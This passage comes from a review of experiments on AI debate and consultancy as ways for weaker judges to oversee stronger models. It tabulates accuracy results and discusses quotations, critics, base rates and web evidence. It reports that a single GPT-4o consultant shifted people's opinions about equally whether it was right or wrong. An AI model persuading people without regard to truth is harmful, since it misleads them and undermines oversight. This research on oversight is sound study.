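| Quotations and arguments | Ordinary | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations | Encouraged abstaining | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments | Encouraged abstaining | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy under either rule, which fits well with the finding that most of the benefit to judges comes from quotations. But this experiment did not test whether an opponent's quotations help, because judges had quotations from both sides in every condition.

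Michael and colleagues give several reasons why debate helped in their experiment but not in this one. Their judges could not look at the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. The judges could also ask questions, and the debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked a reply. Later results support the first reason more than the others. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from questions, and replies also seem to matter little.

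Arnesen and colleagues measured the value of replies by comparing four formats:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could reply to the other | 77% |

Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant came without either side seeing the other's case. The other two may not be due to replies either, because the debate figure comes from a model trained for debating. Stronger debaters might refute each other better than this small model did. But if most of the benefit comes from seeing both sides' evidence, a developer could get it by running one search for each answer and showing the rater both sets of quotations, which is much cheaper than a full debate.

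### Claims about which people already have opinions

Many people have firm views about a pandemic, whereas judges usually know nothing about an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. They judged each claim before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as either two debaters or a single consultant.

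| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for people with mainstream views, but could be due to chance for sceptics.

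The small change in accuracy after consultancy hides a large change in opinions. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for consultants who were right and wrong, and for participants who did and did not agree with them at first. Combining those figures gives:

| Consultant's position | Participants who agreed before | Participants who agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 39% | 63% |

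Agreement rose by 22 points when the consultant was right and by 24 when it was wrong. The consultants' support was almost purely persuasive, because it didn't make people any better at telling true claims from false ones.

The experiment is also closer to the open web than the others. The researchers gave the models both reliable and misleading web sources to cite. Reliable sources were easy to find, while misleading ones often required targeted searches. But participants could not open the sources, and GPT-4o had expanded the search snippets into longer texts, so even an exact quotation from those texts might not match the original page. The 70.1% is therefore a result for debate with web sources but without verified quotations. It cannot be compared directly with the 88% because the questions are too different from those about stories.

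### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the consultancy version, the first model defends its own answer and there is no critic.

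The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
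| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. This is close to the ideal of verifiable support. A good objection in these tasks works much like a good quotation because the judge can check it without having to trust the critic. For example, if the critic gives an input for which a program produces the wrong output, the judge can work through that case.

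In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked less themselves when they had a critic. In a review of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. When it had a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had written. People may do something similar, since participants in an earlier experiment opened fewer evidence documents when they had an AI explanation. Five pairings are too few for Elasky and colleagues to establish when a critic helps in general.

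Here too, replies made no measurable difference. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases as judges who saw the full debate.

### One document and two answers

An opponent is especially valuable in the experiments with hidden stories, because the judge has no other way to see the missing passage. A rater with a web browser could look for it, so an opponent would mainly save the rater time. That may still matter, because raters often don't look.

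The story is also the only authority on its own events, although its characters can lie. A verified quotation from it is therefore strong evidence, whereas one from the web shows only that somebody wrote those words. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on verifiable evidence, such as quotations from trusted sources, but someone first has to decide which sources to trust.

These experiments also give the judge two answers and guarantee that one is right. The side with the right answer always has a real case to make, and each answer is equally likely to be correct before the judge hears any arguments. A model's answers to ordinary questions may be right far more than half the time. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 answers are right, an opponent argues against every one of them, and judges reach the correct decision 84% of the time whichever side is right. They will catch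 42 of the 50 wrong answers but also reject 152 of the right ones. Accepting every answer would have given them 95% accuracy.

Judges can reduce this problem by demanding stronger evidence from the opponent when the model is usually right. Developers can also let the opponent agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, so that it doesn't have to invent an objection to every true answer. But if both answers are wrong, a judge who has to choose one will be wrong no matter how good the quotations are.

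### When both sides have genuine quotations

An opponent would probably have helped with the invented study of rain and vocabulary by quoting the paper's next sentence and the larger study that contradicted it. But if the model had correctly answered that rain doesn't help, its opponent could have quoted the 31% gain from the first study. Either way, the judge sees genuine quotations on both sides and has to notice that one study had twenty times as many participants.

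The size of the web makes this harder. In another invented example, one passage in 50 contains a convincing quotation for the right answer and one in 1,000 contains a convincing quotation for the wrong answer. Each side shows the judge its best quotation. The chance that a side finds at least one convincing quotation in *n* passages is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

where *q* is the share of passages that contain one.

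| Passages searched | Right answer has a convincing quotation | Wrong answer has one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

In a document of 50 passages, a convincing quotation is a good sign that an answer is right. After a search of 5,000 passages, the judge learns almost nothing from one, because a wrong answer is almost as likely to have one too. This is so even though evidence for the right answer is still 20 times as common. The judge would need to know how common each kind of evidence is, or have a reason to trust one source more than the other. An opponent can provide such a reason by quoting a retraction, a publication date or a description of how a study was done. Misleading sources can discuss these things too, so the judge may still need expertise.

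Michael and colleagues compare debate with courts in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, where each side presents its own evidence. Critics of these courts object that the more skilled or better-funded side has an advantage and that lawyers can hold back evidence to surprise their opponents. If the same model argues both sides of a debate, neither side is more skilled, but one may still have more to quote because more people have written in its favour.

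Other courts have a neutral magistrate who looks for the evidence. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, a neutral search did nearly as well as competing programs, but the passages were short and came from a single source. Michael and colleagues point out that an AI magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, and debate is supposed to create that incentive.
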